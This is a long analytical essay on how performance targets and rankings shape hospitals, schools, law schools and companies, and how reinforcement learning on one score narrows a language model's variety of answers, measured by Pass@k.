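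Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target probably saved lives. The target applied across England, so they had no untouched region to compare with and relied on the distribution of patients' lengths of stay. You would expect a smooth curve, but the English data from 2011 to 2013 have a huge spike at four hours. They used the size of the spike, and the gap after it, to estimate how long those patients would have stayed without a target.

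The target shortened the stay of affected patients by 19 minutes, or 8%. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, though many of the extra patients got so little treatment there that their admission looks like a way to meet the target. The extra admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet 14% fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days. The effect on deaths varied with how much a group's waits had fallen, but not with how much its chance of admission had changed. Gruber and colleagues take this as a sign that faster treatment, not the extra admissions, saved the lives.

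A 14% fall in deaths is a large effect for 19 minutes. The estimate assumes that the patients doctors hurried were no healthier than the others, which the researchers could check only for recorded characteristics. Still, gaming and real improvement seem to have happened in the same departments, under the same deadline, and partly to the same patients, so counting cases of gaming is not enough to determine whether a target did more good than harm.

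### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began to publish how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and it later added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Early studies of New York found large improvements.

Those studies looked only at people who had the operation, and surgeons help decide who has it. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 fairly healthy patients, of whom one dies, and 20 very sick ones, of whom two die. The death rate is 3 in 120, or 2.5%. If the surgeon instead turns away all 20 very sick patients and four of them die without surgery, the published death rate falls to 1%, while the number of deaths rises from three to five. Adjusting the death rate for how sick the patients were helps, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows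 more than the state can find in the records. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by following elderly Americans who had had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on therefore couldn't affect who was in the group. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states between 1987 and 1994.

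Bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker patients had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, another treatment for blocked arteries. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. It is less clear whether more of them died, because the result depends on when the New York report cards are assumed to have taken effect.

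The report cards also had some of the benefits their supporters had hoped for. Sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But costs rose too, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the policy did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end within a few years of the first report cards. They also mention anecdotes of hospitals taking steps to improve after bad results, and if such improvements were widespread, the long-run effect could be different.

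The English waiting-time targets probably worked better than the measures used to judge bypass surgeons, because the easiest way to meet the targets was to treat people sooner, which patients wanted. The easiest way for a surgeon to look good was to refuse patients who might die.

### Test scores and what pupils learned

Chicago's public schools raised the stakes on a standard multiple-choice test in 1996. Schools with low scores could go on probation, and pupils with low scores might have to repeat a year. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched the city's test records for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and sank back the next, and whose answer sheets had odd patterns, such as many weak pupils giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. These two signs are almost unrelated in honest classrooms,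 so the two together are good evidence of cheating.

The researchers estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others, as would be expected if the new penalties caused the rise. The true rate was probably higher, because their method caught crude cheating less than 60% of the time when they simulated it by correcting six answers for half of a class.

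In 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision. Classrooms suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average, but only 12.6 points of that gain remained on the retest. Another group of classrooms, with large gains but normal answer sheets, had gained 20.6 points and kept all of it. So a large gain could come from good teaching, and a retest could distinguish it from cheating.

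Teachers can also respond to a target without breaking the rules, by choosing which pupils to help. If a school needs pupils to reach 60 points, an hour spent with a child on 57 may add a pass, while an hour with a child on 30 adds nothing to the school's result, however much the child learns. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) compared Chicago pupils before and after the 1996 reform, and before and after the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law that judged schools by the share of pupils who passed. Scores rose for pupils in the middle, but the weakest gained nothing in mathematics or reading, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

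*The Changing Federal Role in School Accountability* (Jacob, 2021) calls the Act a "historic expansion" of the federal government's role in education. The Act also led to the best check on whether school targets improve learning. American pupils sit a separate national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has no consequences for their school. Schools therefore have little reason to cheat on it or drill for it, so it works much like held-out data for an AI model. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) used this test to compare states that had no penalties for low-scoring schools before 2002 with states that already had them, where the law changed less.

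By 2007 the law had raised nine- and ten-year-olds' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Older pupils' mathematics scores also improved, especially among low achievers. Dee and Jacob found no improvement in younger pupils' reading. The target therefore produced real learning in mathematics but apparently none in reading, even though schools had to test both subjects.

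Their results seem to conflict with the Chicago study, because nationally the weak pupils gained in mathematics too. One possible reason is that each state set its own pass mark. A weak pupil might be just below the mark in a state with an easy test, while an equally weak pupil in another state was too far below it for the school to consider extra help worthwhile. Neal and Schanzenbach suggest that where the pass mark is set determines which pupils get the teachers' time.

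### How law schools rearranged themselves

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used interviews with deans, professors and administrators to study how schools had responded. They had no comparison group, because the magazine ranked nearly every accredited school, so their study is better evidence of how a ranking changes a school than of how large the changes were.

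Some schools reportedly gamed the ranking, which counted the entrance-exam scores of full-time students, by moving applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. Other reported changes affected how schools used their money and staff time. Schools moved scholarship money from poorer students to students with high scores. Careers offices spent more time tracking down graduates to complete the employment figures, which left less time for advising current students.

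Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can be self-fulfilling. Part of each school's score came from a survey of lawyers and academics, who rated many schools they hardly knew. If they relied on last year's ranking, a school's old position could influence its new one. Good applicants and donors also look at the ranking, so a school that drops a few places by chance may lose some of them and get worse.

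A law school that trains local lawyers and takes mature students with modest exam scores does badly in such a ranking, however well it does that job, so it is under pressure to become more like the schools at the top. The interviews make this narrowing plausible, but they don't measure how much less varied American law schools became.

### Do measures wear out?

Most studies of targets examine only whether performance changed. To know whether a measure became entrenched, one has to look at what happened to it years later. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta, in *The Performance Paradox* (1994), argue that most measures don't last, because they stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones. Scores bunch together when people get better at the work, when they get better at gaming the measure, and when organisations get rid of the worst performers. Managers may also suppress a measure whose results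 embarrass them. Organisations then look for a new measure, preferably one that isn't closely related to the old one.

If Meyer and Gupta are right, a bad metric is unlikely to stay in use for decades, and several English measures did disappear. In the early 1990s the NHS judged local health authorities by how much treatment they bought per pound. The health economist John Appleby, quoted in Mathieson's *Take aim at NHS targets*, remembers "gaming and straight lying" in response. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) records only five sets of star ratings, the last in July 2005. In 2017 NHS England replaced the eight-minute ambulance target for the most urgent calls with a target for the average response time, which gives no special reward for cutting a response from nine minutes to eight.

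A measure can stay useful for a long time if somebody keeps moving the threshold, as the government did with England's waiting-time target. By March 2003 hardly anyone was waiting more than a year for an operation, so a 12-month limit could no longer separate good hospitals from bad ones, as Meyer and Gupta describe. Each time the government lowered the limit, the target began to separate them again. At the start of 2001 very few patients were at risk of breaching the limit, but more than 20% were when the six-month limit arrived. By 2008 the limit was 18 weeks, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation.

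The four-hour target has lasted even though hospitals no longer meet it. The government relaxed it from 98% to 95% in 2010, and English hospitals as a whole have missed even that since 2015. In 2019 NHS England began to test alternatives at 14 hospital trusts, but the rule survived, and in 2023 the government set an interim goal of 76%. One could call this lock-in, since officials knew the rule's faults and had designed a replacement, but the rule may also have survived because it works. If Gruber and colleagues are right that it reduced deaths, keeping it was a reasonable choice. Public grading of hospitals has also returned. NHS England began to publish league tables of its trusts in September 2025, twenty years after the last star ratings.

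It is much easier for a government to change how it uses a number than to start collecting a different one, as happened with American school tests. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to pass its tests by 2014, an impossible target, so the label "failing" became less informative as it spread to more schools. This is Meyer and Gupta's problem in reverse, with schools bunching at the bottom rather than the top. In 2015 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with education, that the law had "very real shortcomings", and Congress replaced it later that year. The new law let states design their own penalties but kept the yearly tests. School rating systems still "rely predominantly" on test data, according to the Shanker Institute's *Resources on Testing and School Accountability*.

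A target becomes useless once everyone has met it, but a ranking always has someone first and someone last, even if the differences between them are tiny. Meyer and Gupta's mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect rankings to disappear, and the law school ranking is now well over 30 years old.

Schools can't easily leave the *U.S. News* rankings. Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data for the magazine's college rankings in 1995. Colin Diver, who later became Reed's president, writes in *Is There Life After Rankings?* (2005) that the magazine filled the gaps with the lowest possible values, and Reed fell into the bottom quarter. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard said they would stop taking part, and many other leading law schools followed. They complained, among other things, that the formula penalised schools for helping students into public-interest work. *U.S.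 News* kept ranking them using public data, and Yale shared first place in the next edition.

That is a better example of lock-in than anything in the hospital studies, because schools that had publicly rejected the ranking remained in it. But the boycott did lead the magazine to give less weight to its reputation surveys and more to whether graduates found work and passed the bar exam. Yale also lost very little by leaving. A mid-ranked school, whose applicants may know it mainly by its rank, would take a much bigger risk.

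### Whether targets made institutions less adaptable

Gaming is fairly easy to find, because it leaves a spike at eight minutes or a score that drops sharply on a retest. A loss of adaptability would show up only when something changed, such as the arrival of a better treatment or a new kind of patient. To detect it, researchers would have to compare institutions that had worked under a target for years with similar ones that hadn't, and see which coped better with the change. The hospital and school studies weren't designed to do this, and they follow performance on familiar tasks, mostly for less than a decade.

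English hospitals showed some signs of short-sightedness. They knew from 2000 that the waiting limit would fall every year until 2005, so they could have prepared. Yet Propper and colleagues found that the share of patients at risk of breaching the limit jumped at the end of each financial year, when the next limit began to apply, and then fell again. Managers were evidently working to the current year's limit, like the manager of the two-method laboratory.

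Targets can also discourage people from revealing how well they could do. If the government bases next year's target on this year's result, a manager who does very well gets a harder target. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's line that a wise director in the Soviet Union fulfilled the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They also cite evidence of the same behaviour under NHS cost targets in the 1990s. Holding back is closer to stagnation than gaming is, because the manager could have made the improvement and chose not to. For waiting times, the NHS avoided this problem by announcing the whole series of limits in advance.

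Propper and colleagues, however, suggest that the fixed timetable gave hospitals a reason to reorganise for the long term, although they didn't observe the reorganisation itself. Gruber and colleagues describe emergency departments that installed software to track every patient in real time and hired staff to monitor the time. These hospitals were clearly able to change how they worked, but they did so to meet the target, and they would have to replace equipment built around the four-hour limit if the limit were dropped. These studies did not measure whether the same hospitals became slower to improve things that no target covered.

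## How success with a known method crowds out the search for better ones

Studies of companies come closer to measuring a loss of adaptability, because companies leave a record of what they patented and which products they launched as technology changed. Most of this research relies on the distinction March (1991) draws in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* between exploration, or searching for new methods, and exploitation, or refining and using the ones an organisation already knows. An organisation that only explores collects half-finished ideas and gets good at nothing, while one that only exploits gets stuck at a local optimum. Both need money and time, and March argues that organisations tend to drift towards too much exploitation.

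### Why exploitation tends to win

Suppose a paint company has a spare chemist, who could reduce the solvent in its best-selling paint or look for a new kind of coating. The solvent work will very likely save money within a year or so, and the chemist's own department will see the saving. The coating will probably fail. If it succeeds, that may take ten years, and another division may sell it. In March's terms, the returns from exploitation are more certain than those from exploration, arrive sooner and go to people closer to the work.

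A company that learns from its results will therefore get frequent good news about solvents and hardly any about coatings. Without anyone gaming a metric or ignoring evidence, it will move its chemists towards solvents even if coatings would earn more in the long run.

Practice then makes the imbalance worse. The chemists get better at solvents, so solvent work pays more, so they do more of it. Barbara Levitt and March had named this problem in 1988. In a competency trap, good results with an inferior method lead an organisation to practise it so much that a better method no longer looks worth trying. The two-method laboratory is a simple case: five months of work on A doubled its lead over B, from 20 points to 40, although B itself was no worse than before. (The economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies applies similar reasoning to whole markets.)

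### Thirty facts and fifty people

March built a simulation to examine how quickly an organisation's members should adopt its established views. Reality in the simulation consists of 30 independent facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each of 50 people has a belief about every fact, recorded as 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). These beliefs start out random, so the average person is right about ten facts, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organisation also has a "code" of rules and received wisdom, which starts at 0 on every fact.

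In each period, people learn from the code. Wherever the code holds an opinion that a person doesn't share, the person adopts it with probability p₁. The code also learns from people, but only from those whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5, a majority of one changes the code half the time, and a majority of three changes it 87.5% of the time.

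In the simulation, reality determines only who belongs to the better-informed group. The code then copies that group's mistakes along with its knowledge, because nobody checks individual beliefs against reality. This is much like selecting by a total score.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and averaged the results. In every run, the people and the code ended up with the same 30 beliefs, some of them false, and after that nothing could change. When people adopted the code's beliefs quickly, the organisation reached this point sooner but with fewer true beliefs.

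Suppose the code holds a false belief, and 20 of the 50 people still hold the true one. With p₁ at 0.9, only about two of them will hold it after one period, and probably none after two. With p₁ at 0.1, about 12 will still hold it after five periods, so the code has much longer to learn from them. The organisation ended up with the most knowledge when people learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from people.

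A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. Slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but fast learners got most of the benefit until everyone converged, because they picked up the improved code sooner. Individuals therefore have no personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation needs some slow learners.

Staff turnover can have the same effect as slow learning. In another version of the model, each person leaves with a fixed probability per period and is replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. If people adopt the code quickly, moderate turnover improves it. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they disagree with the code more often and are sometimes right. If people adopt the code slowly, there is already enough disagreement, and turnover only removes knowledge.

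Turnover matters most when reality changes. March let each fact flip with a probability of 2% per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of guesswork. Once everyone agrees, their beliefs stop changing, and their advantage over guesswork shrinks by 4% per period, halving about every 17 periods. With 10% staff turnover per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely.

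A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real company. The result on turnover also depends on newcomers having random beliefs. March notes that the benefit would be much smaller if an organisation recruited people who already agreed with its code, as many employers probably do.

### What learning from experience overlooks

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes three kinds of short-sightedness in organisations that learn from experience. One is neglect of the long run. Ford, for example, got extremely good at making the Model T cheaply, but then had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

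Organisations can also neglect distant places, meaning effects outside the part of the organisation that is learning, or outside the organisation altogether. A company that explores pays for its own failures, but competitors can copy its successes. Each company may therefore do best by letting others explore, and if they all do this, there will soon be nothing new to copy.

The third is a neglect of failures. Organisations promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky, so senior managers have seen fewer failures than they should expect in future. This neglect doesn't clearly favour exploitation, because an overconfident manager may well approve a risky project that a better-informed one would reject. Levinthal and March point out that this can partly offset the other pressures against risk.

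They also describe a failure trap, in which an organisation explores too much. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones usually do poorly until people have some practice with them. An impatient organisation may drop each new idea after a weak start and move on to the next, never getting good at any of them. Exploitation can crowd out exploration, but that doesn't mean more exploration is always better.

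### When a score encourages search

Organisations commonly search harder when results are below a target than when they are slightly above it. A fixed target can therefore end the search for better methods as soon as somebody meets it. If the target is instead set by the best competitor's performance, most organisations are below it most of the time, so Levinthal and March expect them to take more risks.

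Competition for first place adds to this effect. March compares organisations whose results vary at random around some average. A company whose results average 0.3 standard deviations below its rivals' but vary 50% more would beat a single rival only 43% of the time. It would come first against a hundred rivals about 3.5% of the time, compared with 1% for an ordinary competitor. In a large field, a company that wants to win therefore has good reason to try something unusual, even if it will probably do worse.

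This is a serious objection to the claim that metrics generally discourage exploration, since many metrics are used to rank competitors. But it applies only to organisations that care about coming first and can tolerate coming last. March argues that the advantage reverses for those trying to avoid the bottom places, who should want reliable results. One example is a hospital whose manager loses their job after a bad rating.

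### Quality certificates and patents

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman looked for crowding out in companies that had adopted ISO 9000, a set of quality management standards that dates from 1987. To earn a certificate, a company writes down how it does its work, and an outside body checks that it follows those instructions. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, groups ISO 9000 with programmes such as Six Sigma, which aims for about three defects per million. These programmes are all meant to make work more consistent, and they tend to favour results that are easy to measure, such as cost and waste.

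Benner and Tushman's study, *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), covers paint and photography companies from 1980 to 1999. The two industries make a useful comparison because photography was moving from film to digital technology, while paint was changing slowly. Benner and Tushman counted each company's ISO 9000 certificates and sorted its patents by how much they built on knowledge the company had used in earlier patents.

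In both industries, companies with more certificates produced more patents that built on familiar knowledge, and these made up a larger share of their total. The larger share alone doesn't show that exploration was crowded out, because a company that goes from 10 exploratory patents out of 20 to 10 out of 40 is exploring as much as before. But in photography, the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the company also fell significantly. Even fairly cautious exploration suffered, as patents that took up to nearly 40% of their knowledge from the company's earlier work became less common relative to those that took 80% or more. The results for paint were in the same direction but weaker.

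Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), examines whether companies in the photography industry launched digital cameras and similar products over about a decade. Companies that used ISO 9000 practices more responded less to new generations of digital technology, and the effect was larger for established film companies than for newcomers from other industries. This is what we would expect from a competency trap, since the film companies had the most existing skill to exploit. The study is also the closest to a direct test of adaptability, because it measures what companies did when the technology changed.

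### Whether the certificates were to blame

The companies chose whether and when to seek certificates, which makes these results hard to interpret. A film company that had decided to maximise profit from film might seek certificates to cut costs, and it would neglect digital cameras with or without them. Following the same companies over many years helps to rule out permanent differences between them, but it doesn't rule out a change of strategy that leads a company both to seek certificates and to neglect new technology.

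Patents are also an imperfect proxy for exploration, because a patent can be new to a company without being any good, and a company can explore without patenting anything. In the Wharton article, Benner warns that a company that manages its patenting by numbers may get more patents that are each less innovative.

Some stories about individual companies fit the theory. *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (Benner and Tushman, 2015) mentions Motorola, which invented Six Sigma and later struggled to follow its successful RAZR phone with anything equally new. It also mentions 3M, whose chief executive George Buckley partly blamed Six Sigma for the company's trouble innovating. Benner and Tushman concede that these cases can't establish a cause. Competition from the iPhone may also have contributed to Motorola's struggles.

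*Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* (Adler, Benner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2008 study by Tilcsik that provides better causal evidence. Industrial engineers who received ISO 9000 training became more efficient and less creative, especially on uncertain tasks, and the effects lasted three years. Chance determined who received the training, so differences in company strategy can't explain the result. This supports the claim that such programmes can reduce exploration, although a company could compensate by setting up a separate research team.

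Other studies found benefits from ISO 9000. Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021), in *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness?*, found that companies spent more on research and development after certification. Wayoro, Nonguierma and Parkouda (2024), in *Two Sides Of The Same Coin?*, found that certification and patent applications were positively associated across 81 countries between 1993 and 2019. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* compared certified manufacturers with similar uncertified ones and found that the certified manufacturers' financial performance improved after their first certificate.

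The financial result is compatible with March's theory that exploitation pays off in the short run. The other two studies conflict with it less than they seem to, because neither R&D spending nor a count of patents separates exploration from refinement. A company could spend more on R&D and put all the extra money into better film. Still, the growth in certified companies' R&D budgets is evidence against the claim that they stop investing in innovation. Yiu and colleagues also found that certified companies cut R&D more sharply in recessions and when sales fluctuated, and increased it more when they had spare capacity. Yiu and colleagues regard this as good management, but it could also mean that exploration stops just when a changing market makes it most useful.

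### Could discipline help people explore?

*Perspectives on the productivity dilemma* is a debate in which several contributors think Benner and Tushman are too pessimistic about routine. Sidney Winter compares a company's routines to a person's skills. A jazz musician who improvises well has usually practised a great deal, and nobody thinks the practice makes the musician less creative. Winter accepts that practice can lead to doing the wrong thing well, but sees no reason to expect this to happen more in companies than in people.

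David Brunner and Bradley Staats explain how a consistent process can help a company discover things. A manager can easily see the effect of a change in a stable factory, but not in one whose output varies a lot from day to day. Toyota uses this by reducing the stock of parts between stages of production. A weak supplier or machine then causes a visible stoppage, and the staff have to find out why. Toyota loses some output at first but learns where to improve.

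These arguments weaken the claim that consistent processes necessarily harm innovation. But the main evidence is one very successful company, and the examples mostly concern improvements to an existing system. Brunner and Staats themselves say that Toyota's biggest departures, such as the Prius hybrid car, came from decisions by senior managers rather than from such routines. Apparently, a disciplined company can still explore, provided someone decides that it should and funds the work.

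### Paying people to explore

A company might also get employees to explore more by changing what it pays them for. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out mathematically which contract best encourages an employee to try new methods. The best contract tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Job security and quick feedback also help.

Suppose an employee has two years and can use an old method that has a 50% chance of succeeding each year. There is also a new method, which has a 35% chance of working every time and a 65% chance of never working. Using the old method both years gives 1 success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the old one if it fails, gives 1.025, so exploration is slightly better for the employer.

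The next table gives the employee's average earnings if each rewarded success is worth £1,000.

| Contract | Keep the old method | Try the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for success in both years | £1,000 | £1,025 |
| The same, but dismissal after a failed first year | £750 | £700 |
| Pay for success in the second year only | £500 | £675 |

Ordinary performance pay makes the two choices almost equal, so even a slight dislike of risk would stop the employee from exploring. The threat of dismissal makes the old method the better choice. Paying only for the second year makes exploration clearly better, because a first-year failure costs the employee nothing and the information is still useful.

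The example also shows why rewarding failure can make sense. An employee who tries the new method fails in the first year 65% of the time, against 50% for one who doesn't, so early failure is weak evidence of exploration. An employer who can't see which method an employee used might therefore want to pay for early failure. But employees could then fail on purpose, which is one reason to keep the large reward for later success.

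For senior managers, Manso suggests a pay package that includes share options that take years to mature and a large payment on dismissal. Shareholders often criticise such payments for rewarding failure, but in Manso's model that is part of their purpose. Many companies presumably offer them for worse reasons.

### A lemonade stand and two ways to fund science

Florian Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 379 people, by SmartCompany's count. Each person managed a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either adjust the previous manager's recipe and price or move to another location and start again with a very different product. One group received a fixed wage. Another received half of its profits from every period, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. A third group received half of its profits from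 the last ten periods only.

The third group explored more than the others and was more likely to find a better strategy. The threat of dismissal could discourage exploration, but a payment on dismissal reduced this effect. Both groups on performance pay had the same narrow metric, profit, and differed only in when it counted toward their pay. So in this experiment, a narrow metric didn't prevent people from searching as long as they had time to fail first.

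The experiment was simpler than running a real company. Participants ran a business with no competitors and could find a better strategy within 20 periods. A real company may not know whether to wait two years or twenty. In March 2025, researchers in Shanghai and Singapore began repeating the experiment, in a study registered as *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, and planned to finish in April 2026.

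Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, gives biologists wide freedom to change direction and tolerates early failure. The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects, reviews them sooner, and is less forgiving at renewal. Hughes-funded scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than NIH-funded scientists with similar records, and they moved into new lines of research more often.

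Like the hospital comparisons, this one can't rule out every other difference. Hughes funding is generous, and it goes to scientists Hughes considers exceptionally promising, whose committees may notice things that a publication record doesn't contain. The experiment avoided this selection problem because the researchers controlled who received which contract, but its task was artificial, while the Hughes scientists were doing real research. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion, together they are fairly good evidence for Manso's theory.

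### What carries over to AI developers

Some of these problems should be milder for a company that develops AI models. In March's simulation, a person who adopts the code's view loses their old view for good, but a developer can keep every version of a model and restore an earlier one if the latest disappoints. It can also run hundreds of copies at once and have each try a different approach, which would be expensive to do with employees. Benner and Tushman argue that cheaper computing and communication have also moved much innovation out of companies and into open communities, so an idea that one company abandons may survive elsewhere.

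However, storage only preserves what a developer has already found. In the two-method laboratory, a saved copy of B would be no better than before, and somebody would still have to fund the months of work it needs. A full-sized training run takes so much computing that a developer can't do one for every idea. It has to judge most ideas by small trials, and a method that needs scale or refinement to do well may look poor in them, as B did after its first month.

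The competency trap still applies to the staff and their tools. If engineers have spent years tuning their software and settings for one way of training models, a new way will start at a disadvantage even when it is better. Restoring an old model doesn't remove that disadvantage. People also have to read the results of the parallel experiments and choose which to pursue, and because models are easy to copy, there are more results than they have time to consider carefully.

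A selection rule can have the same effect on a model as the threat of dismissal has on an employee, although Manso's advice about pay doesn't apply to a model, which has no salary or job to lose. The keep-if-better rule that Hu and Tang studied discards a version that needs three more changes before it outperforms the old one. A developer can fix this by giving some versions several rounds of changes before comparing them, but this uses computing that could have gone into refining the current best version.

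Copies of a model are also less useful for exploration than the same number of people. Because they share the same training, they resemble recruits who already agree with the organisation's code, from whom March expected little new knowledge. Different instructions or some randomness can vary their answers, but only within the range of approaches that training left in the model.

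## How training on one score changes what a model can do and learn

If copies of a model can vary only within the range of approaches that training left in it, it matters how much training narrows that range. Training on one score could leave a model with fewer kinds of answer, and it could also make the model slower to learn something new afterwards. Each harm needs separate evidence, because a model that solves every problem the same way might still learn a new method quickly.

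### Many attempts at the same problem

Most of the evidence on variety comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. In each round of training, the model attempts a problem several times, often eight, and a program marks each attempt by its final answer.

The competency trap also occurs inside a single model, because the approaches it already uses most tend to earn the most rewards. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with algebra in 30% of its attempts and by drawing an extra line in 3%, and fails in the rest. If each round of training has eight attempts, algebra will succeed 2.4 times per round on average, and the extra line about once every four rounds. Training therefore strengthens algebra ten times as often, which makes algebra even more common in the next round.

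Researchers look for this effect with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, a model gets a high Pass@k score if it has any workable approach, even one it rarely uses. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the natural estimate of p is 1/8. The chance of failing 256 times in a row is then (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion, so Pass@256 is practically 1. Further training on that problem can raise accuracy a lot but can hardly raise Pass@256.

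Accuracy and Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average accuracy is 26%, and its average Pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the 50% success rate to 90% and reduces the 2% rate to zero, average accuracy rises to 45%, but average Pass@256 drops to 50%.

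### Twenty passes through the same problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 7,500 competition mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set, with eight attempts at each problem. They tested it on two sets of harder problems that it hadn't trained on. Over the last three quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average Pass@1 on these sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

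After epoch 5, the model's success rate on its training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on new problems of the same type stayed at about 72%. The training score therefore didn't show that progress on new problems had stalled. The model was increasingly training on problems it could already solve. Problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16% of the training at first and 64% by the end.

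Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Once a problem has stopped contributing to Pass@256, more training on it can only concentrate the model on the approaches it already uses most. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, this can also hurt its performance on others. To test this, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised Pass@256 above the original model's on the harder sets. Training only on problems the model already often solved tended to lower it.

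Chen and colleagues also attribute part of the early gain in accuracy from short training to the model learning to present its answers in the required format, rather than to better mathematics. The checking program requires the final answer to be in a marked box, and when they relaxed the rule about where that box could appear, the original model's scores went up.

### Does the training add any new ability?

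Yue and colleagues had already seen Pass@k fall at large k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They argued that this kind of training adds no new reasoning ability and only helps the model find sooner what the original model would have found with enough attempts.

Chen and colleagues reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. Across three test sets, the original model failed 265 of 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the original model could solve.

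Luck accounts for some of these changes. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts nearly half the time, so a problem can look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next even if the model hasn't changed. Only 3 of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more correct attempts, roughly the number needed to make luck an unlikely explanation for a single problem. The experiment on selected problems is therefore stronger evidence that training can extend what a model solves. The losses are better established than the gains, since the original model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

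Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, point out that a language model generally gives every possible text some probability, so no answer is strictly impossible. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, it has in practice added an ability.

### Keeping Pass@256 from falling

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train hardest on the problems where a higher success rate would still raise Pass@k. According to the formula, a small increase in p raises Pass@k at the rate

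k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

This rate is large when p is near zero and shrinks very quickly as p grows. Because p can't be observed directly, the remedy averages the rate over the values of p that fit the observed successes. With k set to 16, a problem with no success in eight attempts gets nearly three times the weight of a problem with one success and nine times the weight of a problem with two. Problems with four or more successes get no training in that round. The remedy also gives right answers a smaller reward, an idea from earlier work.

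The table gives averages over the two harder test sets.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Standard, 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Standard, 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |
| With the remedy | 37.1% | 79.8% |

The remedy kept almost all of the gain in accuracy and lost nothing on Pass@256. The best of the other training methods in the study beat it by about 2.5 points of accuracy on each of the two sets. On a third set, 30 problems from a 2025 American competition, the remedy raised Pass@256 from 53% to 63%, but that is only three more problems. All these figures come from a single training run per method.

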